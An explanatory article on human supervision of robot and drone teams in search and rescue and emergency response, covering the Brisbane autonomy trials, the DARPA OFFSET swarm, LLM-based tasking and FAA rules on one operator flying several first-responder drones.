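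The human-led teams travelled 14 per cent farther and covered 11 per cent more unique ground. Robinson and colleagues report slightly smaller gains, of 12.7 and 10.6 per cent, because they calculated them relative to the average of the two conditions.

The first detection came sooner in all six human-led missions. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce such a uniform result only about 3 per cent of the time. This was the most consistent result in the comparison, although two of the differences were only three or four seconds.

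The safety result is much weaker. The human-led robots had two events, an attempted climb up a steep ramp and a fall into a ditch. Without directions, one robot got caught on equipment, one fell over and another pulled on temporary fencing. One fewer event would have made the conditions equal. Robinson and colleagues give the average time between events as 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and 371 without. These intervals look about twice as long as they should be. Three robots in five missions and four in the other give

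5 × 3 × 30 + 4 × 30 = 570 robot-minutes

in each condition, or one event every 285 minutes with an operator and every 190 without.

### Faster searching, slower answers

An operator who directs the robots has less time to look at what they find. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin that stood in for the survivor after 43 seconds. The operator first looked at the report at 10 minutes 58 seconds and scored it at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In mission 2, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, but the operator scored it six minutes earlier than in mission 1.

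Across the six pairs, robots detected the survivor an average of 54 seconds sooner when the operator could direct them. But he looked at the report an average of 17 seconds later than when he could not direct them, so the time saved in detection was lost before anyone confirmed the survivor.

The delay might be smaller in another study, since Robinson and colleagues say the operators were not asked to answer quickly. The fixed order made reviewing easier in the even-numbered missions, because the operator had recently seen the same course and objects. He also had no labels or positions to correct. Still, the human-led team's delays were long enough for the researchers to suggest giving operators fewer robots or relieving them of other leadership tasks so they could respond faster.

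Operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene, but did not rate their own performance significantly differently. One operator found watching less stressful but more frustrating, because he wanted to help.

In the human-led missions, the teams spent about 70 per cent of mission time in directed autonomy, working to the operator's priorities or tasks, and 12 per cent in full autonomy, without his directions. He drove robots by joystick for an average of about two minutes per mission. The percentages show who had set the robots' current task, not how long the operator was busy, since a robot can spend several minutes following one instruction.

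Conversely, robots that rarely need help can still keep their operator busy. In the final test of *MOSAIC*, one person supervised a team of robots in a Swiss quarry for 40 minutes. Each of the four working robots was under unscheduled manual control for an average of 8.45 per cent of the time. Because one person handled all four, steering took up 31.4 per cent of the operator's time. Monitoring and troubleshooting brought the total to 78.2 per cent.

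### Why the operators stepped in

A small intervention could have helped most in mission 6. Robots exploring on their own look for frontiers, the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space. One robot squeezed past an obstacle but did not continue, because the software did not generate a task for it on the other side. An operator said afterwards that driving it a little farther, or giving it a couple of waypoints, would probably have been enough. In mission 5, an operator had helped the tracked robots through the difficult parts of the same course.

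Operators also used knowledge that the robots lacked. They sent Spots into areas that suited walking robots, and sometimes sent a second robot after the first in case the first broke down. When they recognised that an unexplored branch was likely to contain objects, they gave it higher priority. The software had been designed mainly for tunnels, and outdoors it could mistake open space for an enormous frontier to explore. In mission 10, this drew the robots away while part of the tunnel remained unsearched.

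The operators contributed partly by interpreting data. In mission 1, an operator worked out the correct position of at least one object whose reported position was wrong. After mission 4, an operator said that an object the detector had missed was visible in another camera frame. He might have spotted it if the rules had allowed him to add it. The difference in scores therefore includes the benefit of correcting the robots' findings as well as directing their search.

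Not every intervention had such a good reason. One operator said trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood and he had felt like intervening more, although the harder course may also have contributed. Another said he took the joystick in mission 7 partly out of "panic", when time was running short, one Spot had fallen and a tracked robot was moving slowly. He could do nothing else while he was driving one robot.

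The operators thought that several of their interventions had only saved time, and some had probably been unnecessary. In a cave run outside the experiment, operators who lacked confidence in the software took control and damaged robots by causing them to roll over.

In missions 11 and 12, the robots did well without this help. Both teams found everything, and an operator said that the autonomous robots had chosen almost the same routes as he had. These missions give good reason to leave the robots alone on an easy course, but little reason to remove the operator when nobody yet knows how difficult the course is.

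### More trust, or better trust

Robinson and colleagues interviewed the operators for about ten minutes after each mission. After watching the robots work without directions, the operators said the robots were more capable than they had thought. They also expected to intervene less in future. These findings come from interview remarks rather than a trust questionnaire, so they don't measure how much trust rose.

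The operators' trust appears to have become better calibrated, not just higher. After mission 8, one operator admitted he had wrongly predicted that the robots' routes would leave too little time to cover the course. After mission 6, however, an operator said the narrow passages seemed to require human help. After mission 10, an operator said a Spot had been lucky to avoid a dangerous area and that he would trust the robots more if they could recognise such danger themselves.

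But the operators did not always understand what they saw. One was surprised when a robot passed an obstacle and then stopped exploring. Another said he was not told directly about a motor fault and had to notice that the robot had not moved. An operator who watches a successful run may learn that the robot usually copes, but not when it will fail. An operator who concluded from mission 12 that he should not intervene would have been right on that course, but the same policy in mission 6 left nine of the 16 objects unfound.

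Two checks missing from the study would have tested calibration better. The researchers could have asked operators, before each difficult passage, how likely the robots were to get through without help, then compared the predictions with what happened. They could also have checked whether operators who had watched the robots work alone later intervened less where the robots were reliable, without becoming slower to help where they were unreliable.

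The operators' change of opinion is more interesting because even after about 100 runs they had not learned everything the robots could do. Their experience also makes the results harder to apply to a fire crew. The two men knew the robots unusually well, and they also knew the software, the types of objects and the test site. The experiment, which the researchers first reported in 2022, tested a particular generation of robots, and one operator said the robots' autonomy had improved significantly in the previous six to 12 months. Better software might have cleared the passage in mission 6 and removed most of the operators' advantage, but it would not necessarily have identified the unexplored room that mattered most.

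### Later comparisons

The benefit also depends on the operator's experience. Jiang and colleagues used simulated tunnels and a robot running navigation software from the same CSIRO team. The robot explored significantly more ground than it did alone when intermediate or experienced participants set waypoints, but not when novices did. Some novices sent the robot into the narrow tunnel that was causing the trouble.

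The robot did better without help in one of the four scenarios. It had no serious difficulty in that scenario until late in the run, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored over a shorter unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, though most had intervened earlier, when there was little to fix.

One response is to have the robot alert a person when it needs help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program on records of 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's intervention would help. The program tended to send an alert when it predicted little progress alone and a large benefit from intervention.

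In a simulation, the researchers replayed each of 40 moments from robots' missions twice, once with a simulated person's waypoint and once with the robot continuing alone. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the waypoint (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This comparison isolates the effect of an intervention better than the Brisbane missions do, because each pair of runs started from nearly the same position, which largely removed the effects of earlier luck. However, the simulated people answered immediately, and the result covers only what happened after individual interventions, not a whole search.

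Twenty participants, most of them novices, then supervised a real Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object detections. In one session, they received no alerts. In another, fixed rules alerted them when the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, the trained program decided when to alert them. The researchers varied the order of the sessions.

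| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the trained program, the robot explored significantly more ground and participants reported significantly less workload than under either alternative. Trust did not differ significantly. This is encouraging because supervision can improve without people trusting the robot more. Telling them when to look at it may be enough. An operator in the Brisbane study had asked for something similar so he could reach robots in trouble sooner. But a person was in charge in every session with the real Spot, so those sessions cannot show how the robot would have done alone.

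In another recent comparison, *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) used a program as the supervisor in simulated rescues. The robots completed more of the search when the program allocated their tasks than when they only shared information. But exploring more did not necessarily lead to more rescues, because the robots also had to guide victims to an exit. The Brisbane missions ended at finding objects, so they cannot show whether the extra ground covered under an operator's direction would have saved more people.

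## One commander and a swarm of a hundred robots

The operators in Brisbane had three or four robots each, and steering one by joystick took all their attention. In November 2021, two teams of engineers tried to put more than a hundred robots under one person's control at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. They did this during the last field exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots for operations in cities.

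In the military missions, the robots searched a mock town for a "high value target" and then had to secure it. Printed tags represented enemy fighters, bombs, civilians and clues, and some could disable a nearby robot by Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it. The researchers propose disaster response as a later use, including safety inspections and wildfire tracking, but the exercises did not test it. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the roboticist Julie Adams also suggests using drones to burn off undergrowth along ridges at night, a dangerous job that firefighters now do on foot.

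Adams studied the operators of one of the two teams, CCAST, which Raytheon BBN led. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", though its evidence supports a narrower claim. The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked in a cinder-block room out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a 3D model.

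### From a play to five drones

The operator mostly gave orders by choosing a play, a prepared group tactic that software fits to the situation. The CCAST team called plays "tactics", but Adams compares them to the plays a quarterback selects and adjusts in American football. One of the most common plays was surveying the outside of a building.

To survey a building, the operator clicks on it in the model and then on the survey play. Default settings fill in details such as the permitted altitude, and she can change them. She can also choose the drones herself. If she doesn't, a program called the dispatcher picks the nearest drones that have the right cameras, enough battery and no other job. Four drones with forward-facing cameras survey the walls, and a fifth with a downward-facing camera surveys the roof.

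In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) describe how each drone then climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route. It flies above the rooftops, descends beside the building, sometimes to about five metres from the ground, and looks for tags. Then it flies back to its take-off point without further orders.

The play can go wrong at every step. If the dispatcher finds no suitable drones, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed". A drone blocked by another hovers while it looks for a new route, draining a battery that lasts only 10 to 20 minutes. The operator can "nudge" the blocked drone, which makes it climb before planning again. An enemy tag can also disable a drone, which then returns to the launch area without surveying its wall.

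Some failures produce no message. A drone may lose its connection, or it may never start a new job because it is still busy with an earlier one of higher priority. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) reports that operators learned which robots had become unreliable, while the dispatcher kept treating them as available. The operators then preferred to pick working robots by hand.

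For the start of a mission, the team prepared a plan containing many plays, which the operator could launch with a single signal. On 16 November, one signal started eight plays, each covering several buildings.

### Fan-out when one order moves several robots

The fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs its own share of the operator's time. Walker and colleagues say it no longer applies when an operator treats the whole swarm as one thing. It can still be useful if it counts plays instead of robots. In an invented example, calling a play takes 20 seconds and keeps five drones busy for ten minutes:

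plays = (600 + 20) / 20 = 31

robots = 31 × 5 = 155

If the operator doesn't trust the dispatcher and chooses all five drones by hand, each play takes 100 seconds to call. She can then keep only (600 + 100) / 100 = 7 plays going, or 35 robots. Her fan-out falls by more than three-quarters, even though the drones are as capable as before.

Failures add to the commander's workload. With automatic assignment, 100 drones need 20 plays, which take 400 seconds of each 620-second cycle. If ten drones then get into trouble and each needs 30 seconds of individual attention, the total rises to 700 seconds and she falls behind. Plays reduce the time she spends on routine work, but the time she spends rescuing individual drones still grows with the size of the swarm.

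In the real missions, operators began by launching large groups of robots and watching them. Later, as faults accumulated and the remaining tasks required precise positioning, they often ended up directing robots one at a time.

Intervening early can also worsen a swarm's performance, because the swarm may need time to adjust after an order. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". CCAST's operators usually gave blocked drones time to find their own way, but on 16 November, with important visitors watching, the operator intervened sooner.

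### Measuring workload during a mission

In the earlier exercises, Adams relied on self-reports. About every ten minutes, operators rated their stress, fatigue and five kinds of workload: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. In the final exercise, they gave these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. They also wore a microphone to record speech and a chest strap to record heart rate, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table recorded noise.

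Neural networks estimated each kind of workload from the sensor readings. The program combined these estimates every five seconds into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. This threshold came from earlier laboratory work and a workload-modelling tool.

The study covered two operators, both of whom had helped develop the system and spent several hours a week using it. The study includes sensor data from 12 shifts, four of which took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots because it was raining.

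Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The paper's figure of 3.19 per cent apparently comes from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Eight of the 12 shifts included some overload, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

These figures are less precise than they look. The operators could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The figures therefore could not directly show overload from watching too many things at once, an obvious danger with a swarm. The noise meter also failed for long periods, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

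Stress probably pushed some scores the other way. As the operator launched the plan on 16 November, the program estimated physical workload at 61, although the operator was not doing anything strenuous. The stress of being watched by visitors had probably raised the operator's heart rate, and with it the estimate.

The ratings are inconclusive. Operators rated their workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the estimates from sensor data averaged about 47. One operator accounted for 70 per cent of the overload estimates but did not recall being too overloaded to perform well. The other had far fewer, yet described feeling "red lined" when choosing robots individually. Ratings taken every ten minutes can also miss a short crisis. On 17 November, the experimenter skipped a rating because of a distraction, and it would have coincided with a high estimate.

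Later work has tried to test such estimates against known levels of demand, which the OFFSET study did not have. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) draws on an experiment in which people worked beside a robot on disaster-response tasks that the researchers had made either easier or harder.

### What preceded overload

The timing of the overload is more informative than its total. The most severe episodes came on two days, with the same operator.

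| Time | What the operator was doing | Estimated workload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | Finding out which drones were still blocked and why others were coming back | Peak of 70, the highest in the study |
| 16 November, 10:23 to 10:25 | Calling plays for larger groups while drones blocked one another | Overload for 2 min 10 s |
| 16 November, 10:43 to 10:46 | Working out how many robots were still active and which drones needed batteries | Overload for 3 min 35 s |
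| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | Trying to give orders after repeated network failures | Overload for 4 min 15 s |

In two of the four episodes, the operator was trying to find out what had happened to the robots. The longest episode came when hardly any robots were flying, while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots after several network failures. Half an hour later, the same operator had more than 100 simulated robots at work, and the estimates rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

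Simulated robots are easier to manage because they never block one another and always carry out their orders. Even so, the comparison suggests that uncertainty and repair work overload an operator more than the number of robots does. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots supervising simulated delivery drones, likewise argues that the number of aircraft per person is unlikely to be the key measure when the aircraft handle unexpected events themselves.

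The other main complaint was having to choose robots by hand. At one point, an operator had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a wrong choice could endanger the safety crew. Both operators also found that people talking to them added to their work, as an incident commander with urgent questions would.

### Whether one person supervised a hundred

In the shifts with workload data, no single operator deployed more than 100 real robots. On 16 November, the team set out 91 real robots, and the operator deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After 30 simulated robots were added later, the number of different robots deployed reached 103. The team planned to use 118 real robots the next day, but network failures ruined the plan. On 18 November, the team set out 140 real robots and used two operators.

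These counts are also a poor measure of how many robots were working at once. Brown and Adams report that most of the drones on 16 November had returned within 15 minutes, because they had finished, run low on power or met an enemy tag. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says the project deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, but the team had 183 real robots in total at the final exercise.

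The other OFFSET team offers better evidence of how many robots one person can control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that one person controlled 174 real robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. It is therefore reasonable to believe that one person can give orders to more than 100 robots, but this result doesn't show how well that person can look after them.

Adams and colleagues say the operators completed their missions. Walker and colleagues, from the same team, make a weaker claim, that the operator generally achieved "at least some of the scenario objectives each mission". The swarm did survey every building in the exercise, an achievement for cheap robots in a crowded town. But on 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles an hour, drones of one model began to fall from the sky soon after launch. The operator tried to recall the remaining drones of that model after a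 period when the display had stopped updating.

The low average workload includes days like that one, when the operator spent long periods waiting for engineers to fix the network. Waiting counts as normal workload, so a less reliable system can make the share of time in overload look smaller.

A completed mission also does not show that the operator knew what each robot was doing. The researchers measured workload, stress and fatigue, but did not use freeze-probe questions or any other test of awareness. The operators' accounts suggest large gaps in awareness. When a robot stopped, they had to guess whether it had crashed, broken down or lost its connection. Zooming in on it hid most of the town. One operator recalled "flying blind" when giving orders while the displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

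Adams argues that an operator does not need every detail, and this is right for robots that are working properly. But in a rescue, the operator has to know which rooms remain unsearched because a robot failed, and a display that summarises the swarm could easily omit them.

The tags also made the operator's job easier because a camera can identify a printed tag quickly and reliably. The operator therefore had little of the checking that took up so much time in the Subterranean Challenge. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable detector might increase workload. If a hundred robots sent doubtful pictures of possible casualties, checking them could occupy several people, in addition to the work of commanding the swarm.

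### Everyone else on the team

The single operator also had a lot of help. Colleagues wrote the mission plan in advance and tested it in simulation. During a shift, others ran the dispatcher, watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and walked through the launch area reviving disabled drones. A team leader sometimes told the operator which plays to call, and the experimenter relayed radio messages.

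The second team divided the work into five roles, based on how much responsibility one person could handle without overload. The swarm commander set the objectives and plan, and a swarm operator commanded the robots directly. A health engineer diagnosed faults remotely, while a field operations officer and support staff handled the launch area. A fire service that bought such a swarm and hired only one operator would leave most of these roles unfilled.

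Splitting the operator's job between two people might help, but the evidence is limited. On 18 November, CCAST's two operators each took part of their half of the town. One found the work easier, and that operator's sensors showed no overload. The other, who wore no sensors, found it harder because the two had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what.

American civil rules are far more cautious than these exercises. *GURU* (2026) notes that one person may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Adams presents the OFFSET results as a first step towards changing this rule, not as proof that one person can safely fly several drones.

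### Giving the goal in words

An operator can use only the plays that someone has already prepared. Since 2025, several groups have used large language models to turn an ordinary sentence into tasks for a robot team, which could let the operator assign work without searching a menu or needing a prepared play.

In September 2025, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Microsoft demonstrated a program called MAESTRO. A researcher began with simple orders, such as having a ground robot take five steps forward, and worked up to "search this area and find a cold bag". To do this, the program had to find a robot with a thermal camera, move it close enough to the bag and use the camera to read the temperature. The laboratory calls the demonstration a proof of concept and suggests disaster response as a possible use. Its account includes no measurements of the operator's workload or ability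 to spot a bad plan.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, measured the workload of ten drone operators, from novices to experts, who directed three simulated drones through ten disaster scenes. Operators could speak or mark a picture, and a language model broke each request into tasks and wrote the code for the drones. Compared with a traditional command interface, this cut task completion time by about 64 per cent and the NASA-TLX workload score by 43 per cent, but raised the success rate by only 7 per cent.

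In this system, the drones do not fly until the operator approves the plan. She sees a short summary and can also inspect the model's reasoning and the code. If she knows of a sudden gust that is missing from the model's information, she can reject the plan and say why, and the model writes another. Ji and colleagues describe this arrangement as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". That claim is too strong, because approval ensures that the drones receive the plan she accepted, but she may have missed an error in it. The main results cover speed, success and workload, but not how often operators catch a wrong plan.

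Other studies also don't test how well a person supervises the software. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, seven volunteers told two robot arms what to remove from a battery. The software planned all 14 actions as they intended, so the volunteers had no wrong plans to catch. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) scores the correctness of plans in 22 scenarios, including a fire rescue, and *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) counts successful missions.

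*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) comes closer to the problem that OFFSET exposed. The researchers recorded volunteers' heart rate and skin response while they worked with a robot swarm. Both measures stayed fairly stable when the robots could start a task at once, but rose when something the task required was missing and the volunteer had to send robots to look for an alternative. Making robots easier to instruct may therefore do little to help an operator at the hardest moments, when the difficulty is deciding what to do.

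Experimenters could measure how well operators catch errors by planting mistakes, such as a plan that sends a drone without a thermal camera to look for survivors in smoke. They would record how many bad plans operators approved, how many good ones they rejected and how long each check took. Checking time matters because operators have to read a newly written plan, whereas a familiar play does the same thing every time. If reading takes 80 seconds on top of the 20 needed to give the order, the operator in the earlier example can again handle only seven plans and 35 robots. Approving plans unread would save that time and improve her workload scores, but she would miss the errors.

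## Drones sent ahead of police and fire crews

The OFFSET operators commanded their swarm in exercises, with engineers nearby to restart the network. American police and fire departments already send drones to real emergencies, usually with one operator for each drone in the air. Drone-as-first-responder programmes keep drones in docks around a city and fly them to emergency calls, where they often arrive before the crews. For the first few minutes, the people deciding what to send may see the scene only through the drones' video.

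These programmes need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because its rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, which an operator across town can't do. The programmes use that permission in quite different ways. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), a set of answers for public agencies, describes drone as first responder as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations".

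### One call, from the dock to the street

Suppose a caller reports smoke above a row of shops at night, and a dispatcher sends two fire engines. The drone operator, whom the FAA calls the remote pilot in command, sees the call on her own screen and decides to launch from the nearest dock. In future, the dispatcher might make that decision, according to a prediction from the head of a public-safety centre in Virginia. *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a NASA-led working group, reports the prediction.

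The drone mostly flies itself. Software on the X10, made by the American company Skydio, plans a route around buildings and terrain and keeps to altitude limits, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. The operator monitors the drone's position on a map, its video and any nearby aircraft that broadcast their position, and can take manual control with one click.

When the drone is over the shops, the operator turns the camera and finds flames at a back window, which the crews cannot see from the street. She tells the dispatcher, who radios the engines. If the department has set up a link, the incident commander also gets the live video on a tablet. The radio message gives him the operator's interpretation, that the fire is on the second floor at the back, whereas he has to work that out himself from the video while doing several other things.

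The commander can ask for another view, but the operator decides whether the drone can safely provide it. Scheff and colleagues explain that in the Denver Police Department, the certified operator has final authority over the flight and responsibility for its safety. That authority doesn't settle who gets the drone when a fire commander wants to keep it and a police sergeant wants to send it to a robbery reported three streets away. A programme that police and firefighters share needs a rule for this in advance, because the operator is badly placed to judge between the two requests.

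If a medical helicopter approaches, the operator has to move the drone out of its way, however useful the video is. The X10 returns by itself when its battery runs low or it loses its link, and it can release a parachute if it goes out of control. This is a limited form of mixed initiative, because the drone can take over while the operator is steering, but only in a few emergencies that its designers chose beforehand.

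Police1, a police news site, describes a car fire on Interstate 5 in Chula Vista, California, where video from the city's drone located the car after callers gave conflicting locations. The highway patrol normally handles that road, but Chula Vista officers also went because the fire was so intense. They broke a window and pulled out a trapped person just before flames filled the car. Police1 credits the drone with saving a life, which is plausible, but nobody knows how soon officers would have found the car without it.

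### How many programmes there are

The FAA's public list of waivers for public-safety agencies had 1,600 entries at the end of November 2026. Most are for police, and only two of the 25 waivers at the top of the list went to fire departments.

These programmes have grown very fast. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the FAA granted 976 waivers for them between 2018 and April 2025, then simplified the process and issued more than that in the next ten months. Over 1,000 agencies held the new waiver by February 2026. Police1 gives a much lower figure for the early years, just over 50 between 2018 and 2024. The two sources are probably counting different things, since the current waiver replaced several kinds of FAA permission.

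EFF points out that some departments with waivers have not started a drone programme, and the FAA asks waiver holders to report accidents and incidents but not routine flights. The official list therefore doesn't show how often departments use these drones.

Programmes differ greatly in size. Las Vegas police have 13 rooftop docks and made more than 10,000 flights in 2025, or about 27 a day. Police and firefighters in Gatlinburg, a small town in Tennessee, together flew about 120 missions between September and mid-November 2026, or roughly two a day (Carey, 2026, *Tenn. FD, PD launch 'Drone as First Responder' program*).

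### How many drones one operator may fly

The waiver comes in two main versions. About 87 per cent of applicants choose the one that generally keeps the drone within 200 feet of the ground, where it is less likely to meet a crewed aircraft. The rest have equipment that detects other aircraft, and may fly up to 400 feet. Neither version limits how far the drone can fly from its operator, except where the detection equipment imposes a limit.

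In July 2025, both versions assumed one operator per drone, and the FAA decided case by case whether to allow more drones. Las Vegas police received permission for one operator to fly several drones that September, followed by the New York Power Authority, an electricity utility, in January 2026. In March, the FAA introduced a faster approval process. Skydio announced that 12 more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, could now have one operator fly up to four of its X10 drones at once. This brought the total to 14 organisations, compared with more than 1,100 that held the ordinary waiver.

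The announcement did not include the conditions attached to each permission, so outsiders cannot check what staffing or training the FAA required. According to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, the agency is generally reluctant to grant any waiver that increases risk, even when a department says the waiver will make officers safer.

Part 108, a general rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, was still not final on 3 December 2026. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The draft would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on that proposal in January, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.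 Police and fire departments still depend on waivers.

### The case for ending one operator per drone

Skydio argues that its software has changed the operator's job from flying to "orchestration". When a drone over a long incident runs low on battery, the operator can send a replacement and keep watching while the first flies back. If a second call comes in, she can launch another drone without abandoning the first scene. If a crewed aircraft appears, she can order all her drones to pause, descend or return at once.

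These features are sensible, but Skydio sells the drones and benefits when a department can afford more of them. DroneXL, which is enthusiastic about the change, describes the alternative as a dedicated pilot for every dock. That overstates the saving, because the old rule limits how many drones an operator can have in the air, not how many docks she can launch from.

The Las Vegas figures give a rough idea of the difference. If each of the 27 daily flights lasted 20 minutes, a duration invented for this example, the average number of drones in the air would be

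27 × 20 / 1,440 = 0.375

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. If calls came at random, two or more drones would be flying about 5 or 6 per cent of the time, and three or more less than 1 per cent. Two operators with one drone each could therefore cover almost every flight from all 13 docks. Letting one person fly four would save a department perhaps one operator per shift, not twelve.

Calls cluster in the evening, and a storm or power cut can produce dozens at once, as the operators who assisted San Francisco's robotaxis found during a blackout. An operator is therefore most likely to have four drones in the air at the busiest times, when she can give each one the least attention.

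The FAA funded the best test in favour of higher ratios. *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes operators who each flew six security drones from a remote centre, first in simulation and then at an airport in New York State. A task analysis had put the theoretical limit at six drones per operator. Unplanned air traffic on top of the planned test events affected the operators' workload, but the evaluators judged that workload manageable and safe.

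The test was not fully independent because Asylon, the manufacturer, supplied the system and most of the operators. Each operator also had a supporting crew. Scheff and colleagues add that the research used a separate ground station for each drone, and that putting several drones on one interface creates different demands. Skydio's operators use one interface.

Wing, a delivery company, goes much further, with 16 drones per operator. Scheff and colleagues warn that such ratios depend on what happens when a drone needs help, and that an operator dealing with a problem should have fewer drones to supervise. In a scenario the working group uses, one person is supervising ten drones surveying for wildfires when a light aircraft strays into the area. Rerouting three or four drones and planning how to finish the survey takes an estimated ten minutes, and dealing with a drone whose battery is failing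 takes three. Reducing the operator's load during those minutes requires landing some drones or having a second operator ready to take them, and paying a second operator offsets part of the saving on staff.

Unlike a delivery drone, a first-responder drone also needs someone to watch its camera, because it is sent for the video. An operator who can safely fly four drones may only be able to watch the video from one of them properly. The FAA is mainly concerned with whether the aircraft will hit anything, but an incident commander also needs to know whether anyone is looking at the back of the building. A department could have a colleague watch the video while the operator flies, but then it needs two people again. Denver was even more cautious when it started and used two operators for each drone.

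### Brittle failure

Automation can make four drones look easy to supervise until something goes wrong. The NASA study *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes brittle failure, in which an automated system meets conditions outside its design and suddenly fails. The operator then has to take over, but may not understand the situation because the automation has been handling it.

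Suppose a drone is hovering over a fire as the wind rises. The software tilts it further into the wind and runs the motors harder, which keeps the picture steady, so the operator has no reason to worry. Then the wind exceeds what the motors can manage, and the drone drifts towards a power line. The operator now has a few seconds to find out which way it is moving, what is nearby and how much battery it has left. The software had compensated well for ten minutes, but this hid the signs that would have prepared her. A display of the motors' spare power would have given her some warning.

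The NASA experiment tested whether people notice trouble while it is still developing. Ten certified drone pilots, with an average of 115 hours' experience, each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the firebreaks that bulldozers were cutting. In one emergency, a drone's battery began to drain unusually fast. In another, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. As with the OFFSET swarm, the pilots could respond with a few prepared plays, such as sending drones back to base.

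Each pilot faced both emergencies with and without an assistant program. The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the last four minutes, and sent chat messages when the score changed. When the score reached 50, it recommended a play. Pilots could type "why" to ask for its reasons.

| Emergency | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
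| One battery draining | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Poor visibility for all drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The paper reports no significant difference in performance, but the battery result is hard to dismiss. Eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, so one-sided a result would come up less than 1 per cent of the time:

2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

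In the poor-visibility emergency, only five of the ten participants acted without the assistant, taking an average of 67 seconds. All ten acted when they had the assistant, taking an average of 34 seconds. These averages understate the difference because the unaided one excludes the five who never acted.

The pilots rated their workload, situation awareness and trust nearly the same with and without the assistant. Without it, most of them missed a failing battery, yet they rated their awareness at 27.4 out of a possible 46, compared with 27.25 with it. If a department asks its operators whether they can manage four drones, they may therefore confidently say yes and be wrong.

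The FAA now lets some police operators fly four drones at once, the same number as in the NASA experiment. The comparison is not exact, because the NASA pilots had about an hour's training before their first trials and an X10 with a low battery would go home by itself. But the operator would still have to notice that the scene was no longer covered. In the experiment, two unaided pilots recalled the failing drone, and only one of them gave its remaining route to another drone.

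The assistant's alerts were scripted, and its advice was always appropriate. Nine pilots followed its recommendations in both emergencies, and the tenth acted before receiving one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the pilots would have rejected bad advice or kept reading the messages after a week of false alarms.

### What a drone should explain

*Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships for Emergency Response* (Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2019) describes a collaboration between the University of Notre Dame's DroneResponse project and firefighters, which grew from a 2018 demonstration for the fire department in South Bend, Indiana. The next summer, undergraduates and firefighters designed and prototyped an on-screen interface together, working from scenarios that included search and rescue, finding hot spots in burning buildings, watching traffic accidents and mapping chemical or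 radioactive leaks.

Their sample screen shows a river search with three drones, one boat and four rescuers. For a drone, it lists the battery level, general health, current task, position, altitude and camera type. It also shows an alert that drone 3 has found a victim, with a suggestion to dispatch the boat.

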